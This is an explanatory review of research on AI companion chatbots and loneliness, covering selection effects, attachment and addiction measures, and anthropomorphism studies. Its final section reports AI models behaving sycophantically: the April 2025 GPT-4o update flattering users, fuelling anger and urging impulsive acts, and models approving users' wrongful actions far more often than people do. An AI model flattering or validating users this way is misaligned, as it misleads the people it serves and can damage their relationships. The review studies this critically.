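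Zhang and colleagues accept that a survey at a single point in time can't rule this out. They adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, but not for how unhappy people were before they started. They argue that the pattern matters whichever way the causation runs, because it identifies a vulnerable group. If people in distress take their worst problems to a chatbot, an inadequate reply could delay help from a person.

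That is a good reason to make chatbots handle crises well, but it would apply even if companions made these users less lonely. To show that companions feed loneliness, researchers need to know whether the use comes before the decline. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users again after about 12 months.

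## The case that effects depend on the user and that addiction is unproven

Some researchers think defenders and critics of AI companions are both wrong to make claims about users in general, because the same chatbot might be good for one person and bad for another. Many of them also think that words such as "attachment" and "addiction" go beyond what the studies have shown. The two positions often go together, but someone could believe that companions harm isolated people and still deny that those people are addicted.

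### What an average can hide

Suppose a month with a companion lowers loneliness by 2 points for three-quarters of users and raises it by 6 points for the rest. The average change is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that companions have no effect, even though a quarter of users became lonelier.

Some evidence suggests that lonely people differ in how they respond to AI companions. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users and found that the link between loneliness and intimacy with an AI varied with users' age and how insecure they were in their attachments. The product may also matter. According to Harvard University, De Freitas distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment to AI and thinks the dysfunctional kind can arise when a companion responds inconsistently.

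Differences in effect between users are hard to detect. To find a difference in effect between two halves of a sample, a trial needs about four times as many people as it would to find an average effect of the same size. A trial just large enough to show that companions help on average will therefore usually miss an equally large difference between lonely and other users.

This also makes the view easy to misuse, because anyone with two conflicting studies can say that the effect depends on the user. The claim is of little use unless it is specific about which users benefit and which are harmed.

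### Do the rich get richer?

In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), Zhang Qiyang and colleagues predict a "rich-get-richer" pattern, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). In this pattern, people with close family and friends use companions to supplement those relationships, while lonely or isolated people are more likely to use them as a substitute.

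For example, a woman who has fallen out with her sister can rehearse an apology with a chatbot before making the real one, and her sister's reaction teaches her something that the chatbot couldn't. A man with nobody to apologise to gets only the rehearsal. If he talks to the chatbot instead of looking for company, he also gets less practice with people, who interrupt and have problems of their own. Zhang Qiyang and colleagues call the gradual loss of social skills "social deskilling". As his skills decline, company becomes harder to find and the chatbot becomes more attractive.

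Zhang Qiyang and colleagues borrow a model from safety science in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. They do not put all the responsibility on users, and they consider poor governance the most pressing weakness. Their paper builds a framework from earlier studies rather than reporting a new trial, and they do not claim to have established cause and effect.

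Something similar may have happened with the early internet. In 1998, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his team reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they followed up the same households, most of the harm had disappeared. In a second, larger sample, reported in 2002, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. But as SmarterArticles points out, a 1990s chat room was full of other people. A lonely person could make friends there, which nobody can do by talking only to a chatbot, so the gap between these groups could be wider with AI companions.

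So far, research on AI companions gives the prediction little support. In the Japanese and Guangzhou surveys, companion use looked most favourable among people who were lonely or had little human connection, and the Character.AI survey found no sign that it widened the gap between people with many confidants and people with few. These results look more like "social compensation", in which people with the fewest social ties benefit most. However, all three surveys questioned people only once, and none of the results concerns social skills, which would probably take months or years to erode.

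Isolation also poorly predicts who uses chatbots for company. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Relationship status, number of confidants, age, gender and time on the platform together explained only about 3% of the variation in who gave that reason. Everyone in the study already used Character.AI, so isolation may matter more for who signs up.

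### How selection can look like harm

Companion users can be lonelier than other people even if companions have no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 300 are lonely. Lonely people are more interested in companions, so 40% of them use one, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 120 | 70 | 190 | 63% |
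| Do not use one | 180 | 630 | 810 | 22% |

In a town where lonely people were more likely to start using companion chatbots, a survey could find that users were almost three times as likely to be lonely as non-users, even if the chatbots had no effect on anyone's loneliness. Researchers call this selection, because people choose for themselves whether to become users.

Selection can even make a helpful product look harmful. Suppose the companion now ends the loneliness of 40 of the 120 lonely users and makes nobody worse. Then 80 of the 190 users (42%) are still lonely, nearly twice the rate among non-users. Selection can also hide harm, for instance if people who get lonelier delete the app before anyone surveys them.

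Of the 1,006 student Replika users surveyed by Maples and colleagues, 90% reported loneliness, according to SmarterArticles. An association like this does not establish a cause. Stanford University (2026), in a news item about the Character.AI study, states that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", but the first round of that study was a single survey, which can't show that opening up caused people to feel worse.

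### What trials and repeated surveys can add

Critics can reply that selection is a familiar problem that researchers can partly solve with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses the chatbot. If researchers split the imaginary town at random, about 30% of each half would be lonely at the start, so a large difference between the halves at the end would probably be due to the chatbot.

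Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10) and met more people in person. Because assignment was random, selection can't explain these differences. But 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the result may not apply to people who use it for company.

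Trials also have weaknesses. Most last only days or weeks, and people assigned to use a companion may differ from those who would choose one. Someone with no interest in Replika may get bored with it before it could do much good or harm. Trials are more informative about particular features, such as how relationship-seeking a chatbot is, which Kirk and colleagues varied in their study.

Repeated surveys can follow people who chose to use a chatbot, and for longer. Researchers measure loneliness and chatbot use at least twice, then check whether heavier users became lonelier than lighter users who were equally lonely at the start. They should not have if the link exists only because lonelier people use chatbots more. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which lonelier people turned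 to chatbots more, but heavier use also predicted more loneliness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which also found links in both directions.

This is evidence against pure selection, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness. A failing marriage might send someone to a chatbot in January and leave them lonelier by December, whatever the chatbot did. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing users with similar non-users before and after the users start. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used a quasi-experimental approach of this general kind on Reddit posts written over time. But such comparisons can account only for differences that researchers can observe.

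Pi's *only time will tell* describes a review of long-term studies that leaves open whether companions support human relationships or gradually replace them. The review recommends pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plans before they start. This is especially useful for testing whether effects depend on the user, because a researcher who compares enough subgroups after collecting the data will nearly always find one that seems to benefit and one that seems to suffer.

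### Attachment and addiction

In attachment theory, being attached to someone means more than being fond of them. According to *Human-AI attachment*, an attachment figure must be a secure base and a "safe haven" that comforts people in distress, and people feel distress when separated from it. Someone who enjoys chatting with Replika every evening but calls her brother when she gets bad news is attached to her brother, and perhaps not to Replika.

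Questionnaires may not capture reliance on AI companions. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 participants. The scale covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for the AI. A person who thinks it is wrong to insult a chatbot could score fairly high on moral concern without ever turning to one for comfort.

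Even an attachment that met every criterion would not be an addiction. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* treats chatbots as a possible setting for behavioural addiction, which means addiction to an activity such as gambling instead of a drug. Its core features would look roughly like this in a companion user:

| Feature | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Salience | The chatbot dominates the user's thoughts and plans |
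| Tolerance | The user needs more and more conversation to get the same effect |
| Impaired control | The user tries to cut down and fails |
| Withdrawal-like distress | The user becomes anxious or irritable without the chatbot |
| Functional impairment | The habit damages the user's work, health or relationships |

People who have just fallen in love often think about their partner all day and feel miserable apart, so preoccupation with an AI companion and distress without it are weak evidence of addiction. Impaired control and functional impairment are better evidence but harder to establish. For example, a lonely, unemployed user may have lost their job before downloading the app.

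Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most surveyed people only once, so they could not observe tolerance, which develops over time, or show that AI use caused any impairment. Almost all relied on questionnaires, and 20 of the 37 sampled college or university students.

The studies also disagreed about what they were measuring. One described AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year argued that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. Of eight studies that set out to examine emotional dependence, five used measures of addiction. Dagnino and colleagues conclude that emotional dependence is associated with loneliness, anxious attachment and anthropomorphism, but these associations are between questionnaire scores, and it is often unclear what the scores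 mean.

Many of the scales used to measure AI dependence come from research on social media, smartphones or the internet. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales built around addiction symptoms may confuse emotional with functional dependence. An accountant who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline might seem to be in withdrawal when they are worried about finishing their work on time.

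Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, also finds the evidence weak, rating 16 of 22 empirical studies as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have graded some differently. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, states that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, participants kept up the habit of playing word games longer than that of using Replika, which would be surprising if companions were powerfully addictive to most people.

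But critics of AI companions can make their case without the word "addiction". Someone who keeps talking to a chatbot every night, though it no longer cheers her up and she is too tired to work, is dependent on it whether or not psychiatrists recognise a disorder. Weak studies also don't show that companions are safe. If researchers have rarely followed users long enough to see tolerance or failed attempts to stop, these problems could be common but missing from the literature.

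### The questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement comes down to five factual questions:

- **Does disconnection make people see minds in machines?** The suspected chain from loneliness to dependence starts here. Defenders can accept this link, since seeing a mind in a chatbot may be part of why it comforts people.
- **Does agreement make people rely on a chatbot?** Critics expect that it does. If people return mainly for warmth or useful advice, developers could make companions less sycophantic without losing much of the benefit.
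- **Are lonely users more affected?** Defenders expect them to get more relief, and critics worry that they will come to more harm. Both could be right, if a chatbot improves a lonely person's evening but leaves them with fewer friends a year later.
- **What happens to loneliness over time?** Critics expect it to rise. Defenders can live with relief that fades by morning, but a steady rise would badly damage their case. If effects depend on the user, the average may hardly move while some people improve and others get worse.
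- **Does repeated use become dependence?** Heavy use and strong affection can't settle this, because both are compatible with a harmless hobby.

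## Whether social disconnection makes people see minds in things

Long before chatbots could hold a conversation, psychologists suspected that people who lack company are quicker to see humanlike minds in other things. They tested this by studying how people view alarm clocks, pets, God, dolls' faces and robots. If they were right, lonely people should also be quicker to see a mind in an AI companion.

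The idea that social disconnection makes people see minds in things can mean that people who have been lonely for years do this more than others. It can also mean that a few minutes of feeling lonely or excluded is enough to cause it, or that the cause is wanting company, whether or not someone is lonely. Researchers sometimes cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

### The three-factor theory

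Most of this research tests a theory that Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out in *On seeing human* (2007). They wanted to explain why people anthropomorphise in some situations and not in others, and proposed three causes:

1. Knowledge about humans comes readily to mind. People know what it is like to be human, but not what it is like to be a dog or a thermostat, so they use what they know about humans to make sense of other things. Better knowledge can replace it. A mechanic is less likely than a car's owner to think that the engine is sulking.
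2. People want to predict and control what happens around them. Nobody thinks much about a laptop that works. If it freezes before every deadline, its owner may decide that it hates her, which at least makes its behaviour feel less random.
3. People want social contact. Someone who can't get enough of it from other people may get a little from a pet or an object by treating it as a companion.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo attribute anthropomorphism to three causes, which they call elicited agent knowledge, effectance motivation and sociality motivation. Only the third concerns loneliness. A chatbot writes like a person and often does things its users didn't expect, so the other two causes could lead almost anyone to see something of a mind in it. Loneliness might therefore make less difference with a chatbot than with an alarm clock.

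The third cause is a wish for contact, while loneliness is a felt lack of it. Most researchers have measured loneliness instead of the wish, but Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls it only a "proposed marker" of the wish. It may be a poor marker, because in the isolation experiment by Tomova and colleagues, the people who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after a day alone. If years of loneliness weaken the wish for company, the theory doesn't predict that chronically lonely people will anthropomorphise more than others.

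### Gadgets, gods and pets

Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo tested the third cause in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). The paper's three studies differ in what people judged and in how the researchers studied loneliness.

| Study | Participants | Loneliness | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 volunteers online | Measured with a questionnaire | Four gadgets | Lonelier people saw more human traits |
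| 2 | 99 University of Chicago students | Induced with a false prediction | Supernatural beings and events | Believers in God who expected a lonely life believed more strongly |
| 3 | 57 Harvard students | Induced with a film clip | Supernatural beings, a pet, and ambiguous drawings | Stronger belief and more social traits for the pet, but no extra faces in the drawings |

One of the gadgets in the first study was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that its owner has to chase around the room. Another was Pillow Mate, a torso-shaped pillow that can give hugs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Psychology of Exile*. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported at the time that participants rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions.

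The number of participants, 20, comes from a blog post, *creating social connection through* (2009), and is very small for a study of this kind. With so few people, a correlation has to be strong, about 0.44 or higher, to be statistically significant. Even if the observed correlation were 0.5, the true one could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.07 and 0.77. The influence could also run the other way, and the Association for Psychological Science jokingly suggests that having a pet clock may lead to being alone.

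To test whether loneliness was the cause, Epley's team induced it in a second study. Students filled in a 90-question personality test, and the researchers gave them their real extraversion scores to make the rest of the feedback believable. They then told half the students that they would end up alone and the other half that they would have rewarding relationships. The students then rated their belief in things such as ghosts, curses and miracles. Among those who already believed in God, students told they would end up alone gave higher ratings than students told they would have rewarding relationships.

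Being told that you will die alone might make people turn to the supernatural because it is bad news, rather than because it makes them feel lonely. So in the third study, each student watched a film clip about isolation, a frightening clip from *The Silence of the Lambs*, or a clip from the comedy *Major League*, according to Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural*. They then picked the three traits out of 14 that best described a pet they knew. Students who had watched the clip about isolation were more likely than both other groups to pick social traits such as "thoughtful" and "considerate", and they also reported stronger supernatural beliefs. The frightened students saw more faces in the drawings.

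Neither experiment that induced loneliness included a machine, and the paper's only evidence about machines is the correlation among 20 people. The other results are hard to extend to machines because they involved such different judgements. A believer who becomes surer of God already thought that God had a mind. Calling a dog "sympathetic" exaggerates feelings that dogs really do have, whereas an alarm clock has no intentions at all.

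Later papers often miss this distinction, which the 2008 abstract obscures. The abstract lists gadgets alongside pets and gods, then states that the results hold for both chronically lonely people and people made to feel lonely. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, published in November 2026, cites experimental research as showing that induced loneliness makes people humanise pets and "technological devices". A 2022 study of consumer products, *An examination of dispositional social needs, agent knowledge, and two dimensions*, makes a similar claim about people who are "currently lonely", and includes gadgets and robots among the things they humanise. Someone who reads only these papers would think the link from loneliness to seeing minds in machines had much better support than it did in 2008.

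### Do lonely people see more of a mind in gadgets?

Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci repeated the gadget study online with 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016). Participants read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand, and lonelier people again attributed more human traits to them. This was much better evidence than the original correlation because the sample was almost nine times as large.

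In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies in adults* (2024), a study of 217 adults, lonelier people reported a stronger present tendency to anthropomorphise (β = 0.21). But contrary to the researchers' expectations, people with more social ties scored higher on a measure combining present tendencies with those remembered from childhood (β = 0.29), largely because of the childhood part. So the study gives no reason to think that having few contacts makes adults see more minds in things.

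Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test and found "weak-to-no" support for the claim that lonelier people anthropomorphise more. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, they analysed answers from 885 Americans recruited online. They asked about gadgets, as Epley's team had in its first study of 2008, but also about pets and supernatural beings, which Epley's team had used only after inducing loneliness.

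Their paper is a registered report, a strict form of pre-registration in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect any data. They also used a better measure of loneliness. The psychologist John Protzko, who reviewed the plan, noted that the new scale was longer but included the three original questions, and he asked for results with both versions. His review appears with Chambers (2022), in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*

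With 885 people, the margin of error for a correlation is about 0.07 either way, so Xiao and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a correlation as large as 0.2 between loneliness and answers to these questions. A sample of 20 needed a strong association to produce a significant result, and an association that strong is very unlikely to hold for people in general, at least with these gadgets and questions.

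A weaker association could still exist that these questions didn't detect. Xiao and colleagues report "floor responses", meaning that many answers were at or near the bottom of the scale. If almost everybody answers "not at all" when asked whether an alarm clock has emotions, lonely people can't score much differently from anyone else, even if they would see more of a mind in something more lifelike.

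The answers about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings also barely correlated with each other. Someone who calls her dog considerate may be no more likely than anyone else to think that a clock has free will. This is also a problem for the 2008 studies, because Epley's team treated all these judgements as signs of the same tendency. If there is no general tendency, we can't learn much about machines from results about pets and God, and we may not learn much about chatbots from results about alarm clocks.

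However, the less control people expected to have over a gadget, the more human traits they attributed to it, as the theory's second cause predicts. This suggests that the questions could detect some differences between people or gadgets despite the low scores, which makes the weak result for loneliness a little more convincing.

### The dispute over the old gadgets

Xiao and colleagues used the gadgets that Epley's team had chosen for the 2008 paper. An alarm clock on wheels may have seemed almost alive then. Xiao's team collected their data after Chambers accepted their plan in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and some participants may already have been talking to far more lifelike machines. Protzko was worried about the low scores and asked how they compared with those from 2008, but Epley's team had not reported the average ratings for the gadgets.

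The replicators admit in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* that the old gadgets might have contributed to the failure. But they say that when a replication finds nothing, critics can call the materials out of date if the replicators kept them, or say it is no longer a replication if they changed them. Protzko calls this the "updating materials trap". Xiao and colleagues want researchers to study how such choices affect results across many replications, and not use them to dismiss a single study after seeing its results.

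They are right that an excuse like this is too easy to make. The theory was about loneliness and nonhuman things in general, and nobody said in 2008 that it would no longer hold once people had seen better gadgets. Bartz and colleagues also found the association in 2016 with similar gadgets, so the gadgets would have to have lost their appeal mostly between then and the replication. That is possible, because talking machines improved a lot in those years, but it is a guess.

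For AI companions, the age of the gadgets matters whichever side is right about the replication. Clocky doesn't answer questions or remember what you tell it, so whether lonely people see more of a mind in it is weak evidence about whether they see more of one in a chatbot. Newer gadgets would have made the study more useful for understanding AI companions, even if they had made it a worse replication.

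### Does feeling lonely for a few minutes matter?

Xiao and colleagues measured how lonely people already were and did not try to change it, so their result doesn't show whether people see more minds in things just after being made to feel lonely. Other researchers have tested this, with mixed results.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported on attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies, including the film-clip study. Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn repeated that study with 78 people. In the original, the films' different effects on supernatural belief, pets and faces accounted for 12% of the variation left after allowing for other differences. In the replication, the figure was 2%, which chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.68).

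The procedure was very close to the original. Participants heard the films through headphones instead of speakers and saw four drawings per page instead of one, but the replicators did not expect these changes to matter. The sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one. But it would probably have missed an effect half as big, and effects in the project's replications averaged half the size of the originals. The result leaves little reason to trust the original film study, but it does not show that loneliness has no effect on how people see pets or gods.

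The best evidence for an effect of momentary disconnection comes from an experiment by Katherine Powers and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Faces Are More Likely to Seem Alive*. The researchers blended photographs of dolls and statues with photographs of similar human faces to make series that ran from 0% to 100% human. Students at Dartmouth College classified 90 of these pictures as alive or not alive. The researchers used the answers to work out how human a face had to be before each student consistently saw it as alive.

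Before the task, the students got false feedback from a personality test, much like the students in Chicago. On average, those told to expect isolated lives saw faces as alive once they were 66% human, compared with 73% for those told to expect lasting relationships. The difference of 7 percentage points (95% CI 2 to 13) is a large standardised effect (d = 0.83).

But the analysis included only 42 students, and the researchers had dropped five others because they never consistently saw the faces as alive. There was also no neutral group, so the promise of lifelong friendship might have made students stricter about what counts as alive, while the prediction of loneliness had no effect. The students who expected to be lonely were more willing to see borderline faces as alive, but those faces were already about two-thirds human, and the students still did not think that dolls were alive. Seeing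 a face as alive is also different from thinking that software has feelings.

Bartz and colleagues instead made people feel more connected. Before rating the gadgets, some participants thought of someone important whom they could trust, listed six of that person's traits, imagined being with them and wrote a few sentences about how it felt. The comparison group did the same for an acquaintance. People who had thought about someone close attributed fewer human traits to the gadgets, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*.

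This experiment did involve machines, and the researchers assigned people at random. It supports the claim that a reminder of friendship lowers anthropomorphism, which is slightly different from the claim that feeling excluded raises it. Bartz and her co-authors worry that lonely people who get a sense of company from objects may put off the riskier step of making friends, and critics of AI companions have a similar fear. The researchers suggest that remembering a close relationship could help people take that step.

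### Robots

Research on robots is no more consistent than research on objects like alarm clocks, though a robot seems a better stand-in for a chatbot because people can more easily imagine a relationship with one. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) cites a 2013 paper called "Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)" and a 2020 paper on whether lasting loneliness predicts the rejection of social robots. The 2020 paper's subtitle includes the phrase "reduced attributions of unique humanness". If lonely people see fewer distinctively human qualities in robots, loneliness could put them off robots.

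*Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a more direct test, which Jianning Dang and Li Liu ran in China. They divided 299 adults into three groups. One group recalled times when they had felt connected to other people, another recalled times when they had felt disconnected, and the third was a control group. Everyone then watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot and rated the robot's capacity to think, feel pain and have free will.

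People who had remembered feeling connected saw more of a mind in the robot than the other two groups. Their better mood did not explain the difference. The disconnected group gave about the same ratings as the control group. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than roughly 0.3 standard deviations, but it should usually have detected an effect as large as the one Powers and colleagues found with faces.

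This result is nearly the reverse of what Bartz and colleagues found. In their experiment, thinking about a close relationship made gadgets seem less human, while in this one, remembering connection made a robot seem more human. The difference could come from the machines. People don't usually expect friendship from a gadget such as an alarm clock, so they might see a mind in one only when they lack human company. With a robot, remembering connection might instead put people in a sociable mood, which makes them more open to anyone or anything they meet. The comparison groups, the countries and the exact memories also differed, so this explanation remains a guess until someone tests gadgets and robots in the same experiment.

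If it is correct, a chatbot probably belongs with the robots, since it can at least act like a friend. Well-connected people might then see as much of a mind in a chatbot as lonely people do, or more. But Dang and Liu's participants saw robots only in pictures, descriptions or a very short video. People might react differently after an hour of conversation.

### Wanting company

Several of these studies also measured how much people want social connection, which is closer to the theory's third cause, and these results agree better. Before their experiment with false predictions, Powers and colleagues gave another group of students the face task and a questionnaire on the need to belong, which included statements such as "I want other people to accept me". Students who wanted connection more saw less humanlike faces as alive. The correlation was −0.37, but with only 29 students the confidence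 interval runs from −0.65 to −0.01, so the true association could be close to zero.

In Bartz and colleagues' study, attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. People with high attachment anxiety want a great deal of closeness, fear abandonment and watch for signs of rejection. Attachment avoidance, another form of insecurity, was not associated with seeing more human traits in gadgets. Bartz takes this as a sign that people anthropomorphise when they are actively looking for support. Kwok and colleagues, cited in the 2022 study of consumer products, also found that anxiously attached people tended to anthropomorphise more.

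Another explanation is that anxious people are used to searching other people's behaviour for hidden intentions, and do the same with objects. A woman who reads hidden meanings into a late reply from her boyfriend may also wonder whether the printer jams on purpose when she uses it. Her vigilance would then lead her to see minds in objects whether or not she wanted company.

Dang and Liu tried to directly change people's interest in social contact with robots. In one study, remembering social connection made people more interested in interacting with robots, and people with more interest saw more human traits in a robot receptionist called Xiaody and a companion robot called Lovot. In another, participants agreed or disagreed with statements about such interactions, then received false feedback that their interest was high or low. Those who believed their interest was high attributed more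 human traits to both robots. They may have done this partly to be consistent with what they had just said about themselves, but the experiment is one of the few that varied the wish for contact and measured judgements of a machine.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial with Replika fits the same pattern. Participants' desire to connect predicted how much they anthropomorphised the chatbot, but their loneliness did not.

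The claim about wanting company has the best support of the three. The claim about chronic loneliness has the weakest support in studies of gadgets, where the largest and most careful study found almost no association. A small association may still exist, and Bartz and colleagues found one. Momentary exclusion may make people quicker to see a borderline face as alive, but the film study failed to replicate, and remembering disconnection made no detectable difference to how people saw a robot. Reviews can still give a more favourable impression of the evidence. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), for example, states that empirical studies "have supported" the idea that people who lack connection anthropomorphise more.

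Even the claim about wanting company rests on loosely related measures, none of which is quite the same as wanting someone to talk to at the moment. The need to belong is a lasting wish for acceptance, attachment anxiety mixes the wish for closeness with fear, and interest in robots could come from curiosity. The samples were often small, and in Dang and Liu's work interest in robots grew when people felt connected, so wanting company does not always result from lacking it.

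This changes who we should expect to be most likely to see a mind in a chatbot. A student with plenty of friends who has just broken up with her girlfriend and wants to talk at midnight may be more likely to feel that someone is there than a lonely man who no longer wants visitors.

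## Whether agreeable AI makes people rely on it

A student might return to a chatbot because she felt that someone was there, or because it agreed with her about a break-up. The second reason could apply even if she didn't see a mind in the chatbot. Researchers have tested it by giving people chatbots that differ in how readily they agree. Most ordinary chatbots are already quite agreeable, partly because of how companies train them.

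### How training rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a basic language model, trained to predict text, into a version of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on a wide range of good answers written by people or other models. It then gives the model new prompts, scores its answers using several "reward signals", and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. Others measure whether users like it, for example by tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

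People usually rate a chatbot's reply soon after reading it. If the chatbot tells a user she was right to skip her friend's birthday dinner, she may well press thumbs-up, and the rating stays the same even if the friendship ends a month later. Training on ratings of single replies therefore favours whatever pleases people at the time, and people tend to like being agreed with.

Suppose a company scores replies from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how much users like them, and trains its model on a weighted average of the two. A candid reply gets 8 for accuracy and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Training will then push the model toward flattery, even though the company never decided that it should flatter people.

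### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

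Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. After seeing how the model behaved, it changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

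The episode is good evidence that users' ratings can make a model more sycophantic, and that a short trial with users may not reveal the problem. But the update was available for only a few days, so the episode provides little evidence about reliance.

Some users became strongly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company restored access for paying subscribers. OpenAI had withdrawn the most sycophantic version, the April update, more than three months earlier, so these users were not missing that version. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or familiar style more than its agreement. The protesters were also probably much more attached to it than the average user.

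### Training for warmth

A chatbot can be warm without agreeing, but training it to be warm may also make it more agreeable. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues note in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) that the increase in sycophancy was larger when users expressed vulnerability. One possible reason is that models learn from human writing, in which kind people often soften bad news or leave it out.

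This is a particular problem for AI companions, because companies want them to be warm and people often use them when upset. A user who writes that she is miserable and that it is all her sister's fault may be especially likely to get agreement when a second opinion would help her most. But the finding is only about what models write, so it doesn't show whether their agreement makes people come back.

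### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used three collections of messages to measure how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do.

| Messages | Number | Approval by models | Approval by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
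| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

The Decoder describes an exchange in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

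Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points. If so, models approved more than twice as often as people in response to general requests for advice. The 87% in the table is based on this reading.

The comparison with Reddit is less informative than it looks because the researchers picked posts whose writers the community had condemned. This made people's approval rate 0%, and any other judge would disagree with some of those verdicts. The other two percentages cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for the typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. When the researchers counted the remaining replies in various ways, models still approved much more often than people. They tested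 the models between March and August 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

### One conversation about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues tested how this approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a conflict, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Reddit users had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

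Afterwards, participants rated on scales from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship (for instance by apologising), and how likely they were to return with similar questions. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair | Likely to return |
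|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author of reply varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

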